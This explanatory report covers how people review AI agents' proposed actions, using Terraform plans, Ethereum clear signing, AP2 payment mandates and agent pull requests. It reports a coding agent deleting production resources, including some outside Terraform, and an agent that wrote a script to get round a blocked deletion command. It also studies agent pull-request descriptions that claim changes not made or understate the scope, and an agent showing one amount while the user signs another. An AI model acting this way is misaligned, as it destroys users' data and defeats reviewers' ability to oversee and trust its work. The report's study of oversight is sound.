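Running a plan before editing anything is a simple test of whether the record, the configuration and the real system agree. If they do, the diff will be empty. On Grigorev's new laptop, a plan run before the second website was added would have listed the entire course platform as new. HashiCorp recommends a similar check after someone restores a missing object to the record. But the diff won't show an object that is missing from both the record and the configuration.

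A saved plan offers extra protection against mistaken deletions. If the agent had saved a destroy plan while the state file still listed only the duplicates, Terraform would have refused to apply it once the production state file replaced that one, because the lineage would no longer have matched. Separate projects also limit the damage, because a destroy command can delete only the resources listed in its own state file. Grigorev has now split the two websites, as Claude Code had suggested.

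Reviewers would also benefit from a line at the top of each plan describing the baseline, such as "local state file, 0 resources, created two minutes ago". The line would also show a sudden jump from 0 resources to a hundred. But more detail can disrupt people's work. According to IBM, Terraform used to report every change it detected outside its control, but the long lists interrupted people, so since version 1.2.0 it has reported only the changes related to what it proposes to modify.

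### Values known only after approval

The plan for the customer database shows its new address as "(known after apply)" because Amazon will choose the address when it creates the database. Any other resource that uses the address also gets an unknown value. Terraform requires providers to mark values they cannot predict as unknown instead of guessing. Cloud Posse notes that Terraform always prompts for approval but does not always show the exact details.

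Terraform fills in missing values after approval. According to a reply in the forum thread *Does a framework resource plan modifier run multiple times like a validator?*, the provider plans each resource again once those values are available. If the second plan would turn an approved update into a deletion and replacement, Terraform stops with an error. The provider therefore has to show a replacement in the first plan whenever an unknown value might force one, even if the replacement later proves unnecessary.

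Most unknown values are harmless identifiers. But if a firewall rule admits traffic from an address range that another resource will supply, the plan looks the same whether that range is one office or the whole internet.

Automated checks have the same limitation. Sentinel, HashiCorp's tool for enforcing rules on plans, runs after planning and before any change, so it can't test values that don't exist yet. In *Computed/ Known after apply values in Hashicorp Sentinel*, a troubleshooter who blogs as tiny attributes a very large share of people's problems with Sentinel to this limitation. A good rule would refer unknown values to a person, much as the approval ledger does with missing evidence.

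A team can avoid the problem by first creating the resource that supplies the value, then planning the rest once the value is known. This takes two reviews instead of one. Alternatively, a postcondition can check the value after Terraform creates the resource and stop any later steps that depend on that resource. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* gives the example of a server that must have a public address. The server already exists when the check runs, so a postcondition can limit the damage but can't prevent the server from being created.

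### Effects outside the plan

Terraform describes a database by its settings, not its rows, so the plan to encrypt the customer database would be the same whether the database held 41,200 customers or none.

The plan also doesn't show what else Amazon does when Terraform deletes a database. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* states that the deletion also removes automated backups, but not manual snapshots. Users can keep the automated backups, but Terraform's provider deletes them by default, according to a copy of its documentation published by OpenFabr. Grigorev learned this only when he looked for his backups. If the database has a read replica, a copy that tracks the original, Amazon turns the replica into an independent database. The Ministry of Justice warns that Terraform cannot reattach the replica.

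Deletion protection is a setting that makes Amazon refuse to delete a database. It works even if nobody reads the plan, and it blocks deletions that bypass Terraform, such as those the agent made through the command-line tool. With it on, the plan to encrypt the customer database would fail and the records would survive. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* notes that protection is on by default for databases created through Amazon's website. Terraform's provider leaves it off by default.

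Anyone, including an agent, who has permission to change the database can turn this protection off. In a plan, that step would appear as "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy", which looks harmless, and the deletion could follow in the next plan. A reviewer should therefore treat the removal of a safeguard as seriously as the action it prevents.

Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting rejects any plan that would delete a chosen resource. The user who wanted to add encryption had it switched on, and it blocked the plan. But the setting is part of the resource's entry in the configuration, so if an agent deletes the whole entry, it also removes the setting, and Terraform will delete the database. HashiCorp also advises using `prevent_destroy` sparingly, because it blocks legitimate replacements.

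Policy checks can examine every plan without getting tired. For each resource, the machine-readable version lists the actions Terraform will take, and for the customer database these are:

```
"actions": ["delete", "create"]
"action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
```

A rule could block every plan that deletes a database until a named person approves it. Whether a rule catches the deletion depends on which part of the plan it checks. HashiCorp describes Sentinel as testing the planned outcome, which in this case is one encrypted database. A rule that requires encryption would therefore pass this plan, even though it empties the database, and would flag the current system.

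Policy checks also work only if every change has to go through them. Claude Code ran Terraform from Grigorev's laptop and deleted some resources without Terraform, so neither action would have gone through a check in a shared pipeline. Grigorev recalls reading about an agent that found a deletion command blocked and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. He concludes that an agent should have no access to production. He still keeps everything for his own small project in one cloud account, but he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he reads every plan himself.

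If prevention fails, recovery depends on a backup that the same command cannot delete. Grigorev now exports the database to separate storage and builds a fresh copy from the backup every night, then runs a test query to confirm that it works. A copy made at 2 a.m. still lacks homework that students submit that afternoon. AWS support may be able to recover a database up to six days after its deletion, but AWS does not promise this.

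All of this bears on whether a reviewer should approve a replacement, and hardly any of it appears in a plan. For the customer database, a few more lines would be enough:

```
Records now:        41,200
Records afterwards: 0 (no snapshot named)
Backups deleted:    7 automatic
Backups kept:       none
Protection:         off
```

Software can fill in every line with a read-only query to the database and another to Amazon. The plan for a replacement that restores the customer records from a snapshot would then look very different from one that loses them.

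## Typed transactions: what a signer sees and what is signed

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of payments that thousands of independent computers keep in agreement. It also runs smart contracts, which are programs that can hold money and move it when someone calls them. To pay someone or call a contract, a user uses a wallet, which is an app or small separate device that keeps the user's secret key. The wallet displays the requested transaction and, if the user approves, signs it with the key.

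An Ethereum signature covers the exact data of the transaction. If anyone changes a single digit afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the network rejects the transaction. Once the network has carried out a transaction, usually no bank or administrator can reverse it. Ethereum is a clean test of typed proposals because nobody can alter a proposal after the user signs it. When a user approves a harmful transaction, usually either the screen didn't show the harm or the user missed it.

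All of this assumes that the wallet signs the data it displays. Faridi (2026), in *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw*, reported that Ledger had addressed a flaw in its Ethereum app that affected the link between displayed and signed data.

### Giving a message named fields

Users also sign messages that a contract will act on later, such as an offer to exchange tokens. Wallets used to display these as a long string of letters and digits. Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, replaced the string with a typed structure. An application declares the fields of each kind of message, for example:

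```
Mail(address from,address to,string contents)
```

The wallet can then show the sender, the recipient and the contents separately.

A signing algorithm works on plain bytes, so the wallet first has to encode the message. The same message must always produce the same bytes, or a contract might reject a valid signature. Different messages must also produce different bytes:

if *m₁* ≠ *m₂*, then *encode*(*m₁*) ≠ *encode*(*m₂*)

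Otherwise, a signature on one message would also be valid for another. Ethereum originally broke this rule, because a free-form message made up of the bytes of a transaction had the same encoding as the transaction itself. Developers fixed this by putting a fixed prefix in front of messages. EIP-712 messages have their own prefix, and the wallet signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of

*prefix* ‖ *domain* ‖ *hash*(*type*, *values*)

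where ‖ joins the parts end to end. The domain is a fingerprint of details such as the application's name, the blockchain and the contract that will check the signature. Two applications might both define a message called "Transfer" with identical fields, and the domain stops a signature meant for one from working in the other.

The encoding therefore distinguishes every message from every other, just as a checkable display has to distinguish acceptable results from unacceptable ones. But it does this for computers, and a person reading two messages may still be unable to tell them apart. The encoding also doesn't limit how often someone can use a signature. Bloemen and colleagues leave each application to reject messages it has already acted on, so a user who approves one exchange has to trust the contract not to carry it out twice.

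### From 1,000,000 to 1 USDT

A value's type reveals little about what the value means. Ethereum's two best-known kinds of token both have a function called `transfer(address,uint256)`, where `uint256` is a whole number. That number is an amount for tokens that work like money, but it identifies a particular item for collectibles.

*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a descriptor, a file that tells a wallet how to turn the fields of a transaction or message into readable text. The standard is still a draft, but wallets already use it. The official tutorial *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730* divides a descriptor into three parts: the contracts it applies to, names and constants, and display instructions for each function. The descriptor is separate from the contract, so developers can write one for a contract that is already running.

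The standard's first example is a token transfer. Suppose a wallet receives this request, shortened here, for Tether, a token that tracks the US dollar and has the ticker USDT:

```
chain:       1 (Ethereum)
contract:    0xdAC1...1ec7
function:    a9059cbb
argument 1:  0xd8dA...6045
argument 2:  1000000
```

The wallet first checks that the descriptor lists this contract on this chain. It then finds the function by hashing each signature in the descriptor and comparing the first four bytes of each hash with `a9059cbb`, which stands for `transfer(address,uint256)`. For this function, the descriptor gives the heading "Send" and identifies the first argument as the recipient and the second as an amount of the contract's own token.

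To display the amount, the wallet needs to know the token's decimals, *d*. Token contracts store only whole numbers, so each one counts in a small fraction of its unit:

*amount* = *value* / 10^*d*

Tether has six decimals, so 1,000,000 / 10⁶ = 1. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* gives the resulting screen:

```
Send
Amount  1 USDT
To      vitalik.eth
```

If the wallet used 18 decimals instead, a transfer of a million USDT would appear as 0.000001 USDT, even though every field would have the right type and the signature would be valid. Such mistakes are easy to make. One of the standard's own examples gives the DAI token six decimals, when it actually has 18. A wallet that relied on the example would display one DAI as a trillion.

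Tying the descriptor to particular contracts stops a wallet from applying Tether's descriptor to a collectible and showing item number 1,000,000 as "1 USDT". But a matching descriptor can still be misleading. Castillo and colleagues warn that someone could create a worthless token, give it the ticker "USDT" and supply a descriptor that matches its contract. They want wallets to keep lists of well-known tokens and display full addresses alongside names.

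### Instructions inside a field

One of the types in both standards is `bytes`, which accepts any data at all, including a call to another function or another contract. Such nested calls are common. Smart wallets, which are contracts that manage a user's money, usually have an "execute" function that takes another call as its input. Castillo and colleagues illustrate the problem of displaying one with a function that has two fields:

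```
permitAndCall(bytes permit,bytes action)
```

The `permit` field contains a permission that the contract checks first, and `action` contains the call it then makes. If the wallet has a descriptor for the inner call, it can display that call in the same way as an ordinary one. Otherwise, the standard allows it to show a hash. The descriptor in the example labels this field "Swap" and leaves out the permission, so the screen might look like this (with an invented hash):

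```
Execute with permit
Swap  7be1...90c4
```

Both fields are present and have the right type, and the signature covers every byte of them. But the word "Swap" is part of the descriptor and stays the same whatever call the field contains. Although the screen would show different hashes for a harmless call and a harmful one, a reader can't tell which hash belongs to which call, so the transaction is not checkable.

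A transaction's hash, or fingerprint, is useful if the signer already knows what it should be. Foundation has released a beta of an Ethereum signing tool that displays these fingerprints, according to Investegate's *Foundation Launches Universal Ethereum Signer in Beta, First on Passport Hardware*. The signer can compare the fingerprint with one computed on another device. A match shows that both devices have the same transaction, which helps only if someone has read that transaction in a form they understand.

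To explain a transaction with nested calls, the wallet needs a descriptor for every layer. If it had descriptors for 90% of contracts and coverage were independent across layers, it could fully explain only about 73% of transactions with three layers. Castillo and colleagues expect hardware wallets to support nested calls only with restrictions at first.

An agent's typed proposal has the same weakness if a field can contain a script, a database query or a message to another agent. A form with the fields `tool: run_script` and `script: text` passes every type check, even though the text in the second field determines what the action does. The reviewer's software should decode such a field as far as it can and mark the proposal as incomplete if anything remains unexplained.

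### Clear Signing

Blind signing means approving a transaction without being able to read it. *Trillion Dollar Security* (2025), a set of plans from the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, named it among the most significant security problems in how people use Ethereum. The 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit had made the problem urgent.

On 12 May 2026, a working group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched Clear Signing, which combines the descriptor standard with a public registry and a way for outsiders to vouch for descriptors. Ledger had started the standard and hosted the first registry. The Foundation now looks after the registry as a neutral party, and anyone can submit a descriptor. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, cites the Bybit theft as one of the losses that blind signing contributed to.

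At the launch, Ledger's wallets supported the system and more than 40 projects had published descriptors, according to the newsletter Bankless. Sourcify, a service that checks contracts' source code, also lists working implementations by the wallet makers Trezor and Ambire, as well as two free programming libraries. Monad, another blockchain, directs developers to the same registry in its documentation.

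These are signs of real use, but coverage still appears to be small. An open database of verified contracts had more than eight million entries in August 2025. Comparing that figure with the 40 projects is only a rough guide, since one project can run many contracts and unused contracts don't need descriptors. Sourcify is still asking wallet developers what is holding them back, and whether their devices can store a full descriptor or check who has vouched for it.

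It is also unclear how many more harmful transactions people will catch. Hossain and colleagues found that people often approve harmful proposals even when they can see an action's exact inputs. Castillo and colleagues advise authors to test their text with extreme amounts and very long names, but these tests can only reveal a broken screen, not a misleading one.

### Who writes the description and who vouches for it

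Castillo and colleagues expect an application's developers to write its descriptor because they know best how the contract works, but those developers also have the most to gain from making the contract look harmless. An agent that describes its own action is in a similar position. However, developers write a descriptor once for all users, so outsiders have time to check it before anyone relies on it.

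*ERC-8176* defines attestations for this purpose. An auditor compares the descriptor with the contract's code and signs a hash of the descriptor file. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches. Each wallet decides which auditors to trust and how many of them must have signed. The security firm Cyfrin published the first round of attestations. Sourcify points out that a descriptor in the registry is not necessarily safe.

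A project can also attest to its own descriptor. This proves where the file came from but not that anyone independent has checked it. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8176* suggests that wallets label such files "published by the contract/project" instead of "verified". That label seems right. A wallet would also need to show when two trusted auditors disagree.

Attestations can also go out of date. Many contracts keep a fixed address but let their owners replace the code behind it, so an accurate descriptor can become wrong even though the file, its signatures and the contract's address are unchanged. Auditors can withdraw an attestation, but to know when, they would have to monitor every contract they had approved. One proposal from auditors is for the descriptor to identify the stored values that could change what a function does, so that the wallet can check them before each signature.

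Withdrawing an attestation might not stop anyone from signing. A participant in the forum thread *EIP-7730* notes that a wallet would then treat a hacked contract like one that never had a descriptor, and that many users will keep signing blindly in such cases for years. They propose a separate status for contracts removed as malicious, so the wallet can show a warning.

Another participant thinks this arrangement leaves the hard part unsolved, because a central registry is an attractive target, where one false descriptor could deceive people on a massive scale, and wallet makers can't review descriptors for every application. Requiring signatures from several independent auditors would make such an attack harder but also slow down coverage. *ERC-8283* proposes moving the registry onto Ethereum itself, where anyone could add an entry and trust would come only from attestations.

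### Fields that stay off the screen

A descriptor's author can mark each field as always visible, optional or never visible. Hiding some fields is sensible, because a small screen has no room for a technical identifier that doesn't matter to the user. But the author could also hide the amount in a request that lets another contract spend the user's tokens. The signed data would still contain the amount, and the descriptor would be technically valid.

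The standard has a safer way to hide a field. The author lists the permitted values, and the wallet hides the field but raises an error if its value is not on the list. The user then doesn't need to see the field, provided every listed value is harmless. A wallet could also show how many fields it has hidden without this check, much as Wu and colleagues' reports include a count of omitted events.

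Lists are harder. A developer in the *EIP-7730* thread describes a contract that makes several payments in one transaction, some from the signer's account and others from money the contract already has. With invented figures, the list might be:

| Payment | Amount | Paid by the signer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 USDC | Yes |
| 2 | 500 USDC | No |
| 3 | 4,000 USDC | Yes |

The signer pays 4,010 USDC. A screen that includes only the first payment shows 10 USDC, and one that adds up the whole list shows 4,510 USDC. The developer asks how to show only the payments that come from the signer. The standard's visibility rules don't seem to allow this, because they can test a field's own value but not the value of the field next to it.

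This limitation is partly deliberate. Sourcify explains that a more powerful descriptor language would be too risky for wallets, which need to stay small and isolated. It estimates that the format can handle perhaps 99% of cases. The remaining 1% could include many of the transactions that most need review, since complicated transactions are the hardest to describe.

### When there is no description

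If a descriptor doesn't cover a function, the standard recommends showing "Unknown function" with the raw arguments, and forbids the wallet from using an unrelated description. If the wallet doesn't recognise a token, it should show the raw number with a warning. These rules avoid false reassurance, but most people can't interpret raw arguments, so they can only approve or refuse without understanding them.

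A wallet could refuse to sign anything it can't explain. This would protect users who would otherwise approve by habit, but it would also block every new or obscure contract until someone described it. The *ERC-8283* proposal warns that the registry could then become a whitelist of the contracts people can use.

Some wallets also simulate a transaction against Ethereum's current state and report what the user would send and receive. This expected-change diff works without a descriptor, but it can miss things. Inabinet, who writes for Bankless, points out that someone who moves money to another blockchain appears to lose all of it, because the simulation covers only the first chain and the money arrives on the second. A user who learns to ignore these false alarms may also ignore a real loss.

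A simulation can go out of date too, since other people's transactions may change prices before the user's goes through. The signature fixes the instructions but not always the result. Typed fields can help if they limit the result. One of the standard's examples reads "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH", where WETH is a form of Ethereum's own currency. The signer has set the worst price they will accept, and the swap contract should cancel the trade if it can't meet that price. A related proposal, EIP-7906, would let contracts enforce expected changes more generally.

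### Signed mandates for shopping agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies typed, signed approvals to ordinary purchases by AI agents. Google created it and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, in April 2026 (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

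AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits an approval into two signed documents, a Checkout Mandate for what the user is buying and a Payment Mandate for the payment. When the user is present, the merchant first signs the exact contents of the checkout. The agent then prepares the two mandates, and a "trusted surface" displays them and obtains the user's approval. The trusted surface must be ordinary software with no language model in it, so the agent can't improvise how the mandates are displayed.

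Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. If the price or the items change after the user approves, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must refuse the order. The companies that handle the payment check the Payment Mandate separately. Card payments are easier to reverse than Ethereum transactions, and the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute.

When the user is away, they sign limits in advance. The agent later signs the actual purchase, and other companies' software checks it against those limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example with these terms:

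```
Item:      SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold
Item ID:   supershoe_..._womens_9_0
Quantity:  1
Merchant:  Demo Merchant
Maximum:   20000 US cents
Expires:   after one hour
```

The agent finds the shoes for 19,900 cents ($199), so the purchase is within the limit. If the checking software does not recognise a type of limit in a mandate, the check must fail, and the merchant can ask the user to approve the purchase directly. This is stricter than the descriptor standard, which lets a wallet display an unexplained call as a hash and leave the decision to the user.

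The available limits cover prices, merchants, dates and specific items, but people often want something harder to express. One example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to write down, but there is no field for "close to the main stage". The agent would have to list acceptable tickets by their identifiers, and the user would have to trust that those seats are close.

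Units can also cause errors. The documentation defines the limits on a single payment in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, presumably in dollars. Software that read this figure as cents would set the limit at about one dollar, and software that tried to correct for the mistake could set another limit a hundred times too high.

The screen can also differ from the mandate. In one sample request, the agent sends text for the confirmation screen, which gives the amount as "USD 150.00", separately from the mandates to be signed, which give it as 15000. The trusted surface therefore has to generate the screen from the mandates or check that the two agree. If it displays the agent's text without checking, an agent could show the user one amount and have them sign another.

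Even a screen generated from the mandate can mislead. In the shoe example, the size appears only in the item's identifier, so a screen that shows just the title omits it. The merchant's check compares identifiers and ignores titles. If the agent put the right title next to the identifier of a different shoe, the user would approve the shoe in the title, but the check would accept the other one as long as it cost no more than $200. The trusted surface could prevent this by looking up each identifier in the merchant's catalogue and displaying the title, size and picture listed there.

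## Pull requests: checking code through a diff, a description and tests

A shopping mandate has a handful of fields, and software can look up what each one refers to. A change to a program is harder to check, because it may run to hundreds of lines and software can't look up what each line should do. Programmers usually propose changes in a pull request, which asks a project's maintainers to merge new code into the shared version. The code doesn't reach users until someone merges it, so the reviewer can still reject it first. Unlike the reviewer of a coding plan, they can also read and run the finished code.

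A pull request normally comes with a diff, a description and the results of automated tests. The diff lists the lines the author added and removed. The description explains the change in ordinary language. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Software computes the diff, so it is an exact record of the changed text, while the description is only the author's account. Test results are only partly independent of the author, because the project's server can run the tests itself but the author often wrote them.

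### One line that changes another file

Suppose a tool-hire company undercharges its customers because its software counts a hire from 1 to 3 May as two days. An agent proposes this fix:

```
hire/dates.py

  def days_between(start, end):
-     return (end - start).days
+     return (end - start).days + 1
```

The description reads "Charge for the first day of a hire", and a new test confirms that 1 to 3 May now counts as three days. Both are accurate. But the company's invoicing code uses the same function:

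```
invoices/late_fees.py

  if days_between(due_date, paid_date) > 0:
      add_late_fee(invoice)
```

The function used to return 0 for a customer who pays on the due date and now returns 1, so the company will charge a late fee to everyone who pays that day. The second file isn't in the diff because none of its text changed. A Terraform plan predicts changes to a running system, but a code diff shows only changes to the text, so the reviewer has to work out how the behaviour changes. The existing tests will catch the mistake only if one of them covers an invoice paid on its due date.

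Reviewers sometimes supply what the diff leaves out. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer suggested featuring a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's software missed many such references. These references were more common in larger projects, and comments on human pull requests showed a similar pattern. Comments record only the connections that reviewers noticed, so they can't be used to count the ones reviewers missed.

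### Code review before agents

Even before coding agents, research on code review had found that understanding a change is the hard part. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) describes a study at Microsoft that observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers and classified hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but reviews were less about defects than expected, and also spread knowledge, kept teams aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions. The study is good evidence of what reviewers talk about, at least at one company, but not of the share of defects they catch.

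Programmers also widely believe that small changes with a single purpose are easier to review. An often-cited study of a team at Cisco, published by a company that sells code review software, found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line in larger changes. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) combined 12 interviews and a survey of 44 people at Google with logs of 9 million reviewed changes. According to *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, a summary of that work, small changes got through review within about an hour and larger ones within five.

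The evidence that small changes are faster to review is therefore strong, but the evidence that reviewers catch a larger share of the defects in them is weaker. Both studies observed ordinary work, so nobody knew how many defects each change contained. Large changes might have fewer reported defects per line because reviewers got tired, or because much of the code was routine. Farrag also cites a 2015 finding by Bosu and colleagues that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files.

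### How often projects accept agents' changes

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 GitHub projects. The pull requests come from Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot. Most of the results below describe agents from 2025, which were much weaker than current ones.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) used an early version of the dataset to compare the five agents with people working on the same popular projects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared pull requests made with Claude Code to an equal number made by people. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied changes made between January 2025 and May 2026 to configurations for Terraform and similar tools. It separated disclosed agents from "silent"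 ones, whose work appears under another account, usually a developer's, and is recognisable only from traces in the saved changes.

| Comparison | Pull requests | Agents' merged | People's merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* | 7,122 by agents, 6,628 by people | 38.2% to 65.3%, depending on the agent | 76.8% |
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | 567 by each | 83.8% | 91.0% |
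| Barrak and colleagues, silent agents | 349,156 in total, including bots | 87.4% | 78.9% |

The low figures in the first row are partly due to timing. Almost 30% of Copilot's pull requests were neither accepted nor rejected, presumably because they were still open. Of the pull requests that were decided, projects merged between 50% and 75% of each agent's and 83% of those from people.

Within the same project, maintainers merged silent agents' pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than people's. Silent agents seem to do better than people in the last row, possibly because they do more of their work in projects that merge almost everything. Disclosed agents did worse, with a merge rate 8.4 points below people's for the same kind of change in the same project.

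An acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether code is correct. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects rejected 1,497 of 3,225 bug fixes by four agents. But a maintainer may reject a correct fix because a colleague has already solved the problem. Peralta et al. studied rejected agent pull requests and found that only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent.

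Projects also merge code that turns out to be faulty. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific mistake in a merged one. Within 30 days, 74 of 2,012 agent pull requests (3.7%) were repaired this way, compared with 95 of 4,063 by people (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). These counts include only mistakes that someone noticed and fixed within 30 days.

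### Descriptions that don't match the diff

Agents write much longer descriptions than people do. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, the median was 355 words for Claude Code and 56 for people. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked whether such descriptions match the code. They gave each of 23,247 agent pull requests a score from 0 to 1:

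*s* = 0.3 *s*ₛ + 0.4 *s*_f + 0.3 *s*ₜ

*s*ₛ measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, *s*_f measures whether the file types it mentions were changed, and *s*ₜ measures whether its wording fits the type of task. Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below that threshold.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher. When the researchers compared the score with human judgements of 600 pull requests, about 74% of those it flagged were real mismatches, but it caught only 55% of all real mismatches. A rough correction gives a rate of 2.4%. More importantly, the score can't detect a description that is accurate but leaves out an effect elsewhere. The tool-hire fix would score well because it has a short description, a small diff and a test in the expected place.

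The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45.4%, the description included changes that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it understated the scope of the change. A reviewer can catch the first kind by looking for the described changes in the code. Understatement is more dangerous, because a reviewer who relies on the description won't know to look for the rest.

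Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions seriously mismatched the code, compared with 80.0% of the others. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had only 8 of them merged. Many of the 234 may have been unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and "work in progress" labels. Their figures imply that, for the other four agents, projects merged 62% of mismatched pull requests and 82% of the rest. The overall figures therefore greatly overstate how much a misleading description reduced a pull request's chance of being merged.

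A second model could compare the description with the diff before a person reads either. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) tests models on a similar task and prompts them to check, among other things, whether the description leaves out important changes. This comparison might catch a description that understates the scope of the change, but a model given only the diff could not discover the late fee.

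### Whether reviewers look less closely over time

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests from 2025 got no review. People's work often went unreviewed too. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the paper's counts imply that at least one person reviewed 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work instructed an AI tool to do something, such as fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's work.

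*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent pull requests without a review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the figure of about 14% for human pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

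*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether individual reviewers became more lenient over time. It covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest tenth.

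For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same projects. Approval of these fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more generous in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But this is weak evidence of carelessness, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong will approve the code and write fewer comments, however closely they read it. The agents also improved during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality to distinguish better code from laxer review. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts is better evidence of habit, because the planted commands did not get safer as the session went on.

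*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. For these changes, 55.2% would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones, and they relied less on test coverage. This is a sensible policy, but a survey can't show whether reviewers follow it when they are busy.

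### Silent defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested what people do when code passes its checks but is wrong. In the experiment, 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, failed the required checks in two, and had a defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

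Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They readily noticed the visible failures, but those tasks have no comparable detection rate because participants had to make the checks pass before moving on.

Participants' average confidence in their solutions to the silent-defect tasks was 4.13 out of 5. The researchers did not publish this average for the correct code or the visible failures. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a team could not use it to decide which changes need a second look.

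Few participants simply trusted the green tick. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the required checks, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a club member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The faulty version ignored refunds as well. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test input | Correct code | Faulty code |
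|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge, cancelled | $0 | $0 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Let *f*(*x*) be the correct result for an input *x* and *g*(*x*) the result from the agent's code. A test on *x* can expose the defect only if

*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)

Running the first two tests a hundred times would produce a hundred passes and no evidence about refunds. Asking the agent to "check the code" has a similar weakness unless the reviewer knows which cases it examined. Even with the third test, the reviewer has to know that the answer should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task:

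| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that revealed the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced a result that could have exposed the defect. In another five, the participant had the evidence on the screen but misread it, so better tests alone would not have been enough.

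Some defects were much harder to find than others. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 in a task about merging overlapping classes in a timetable. In that task, the agent had written "<=" instead of "<", so its code also merged back-to-back classes. The 39% average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

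After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but those checks more often produced evidence of the defect, and participants recognised the defect more often when they saw that evidence.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result could easily be due to chance.

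These exercises were short and low-stakes, and several participants said they would have checked important work more carefully. On the other hand, two thirds of the agent's first versions were wrong, and reviewers may well catch a smaller share of defects when defects are rare.

### What an agent should attach

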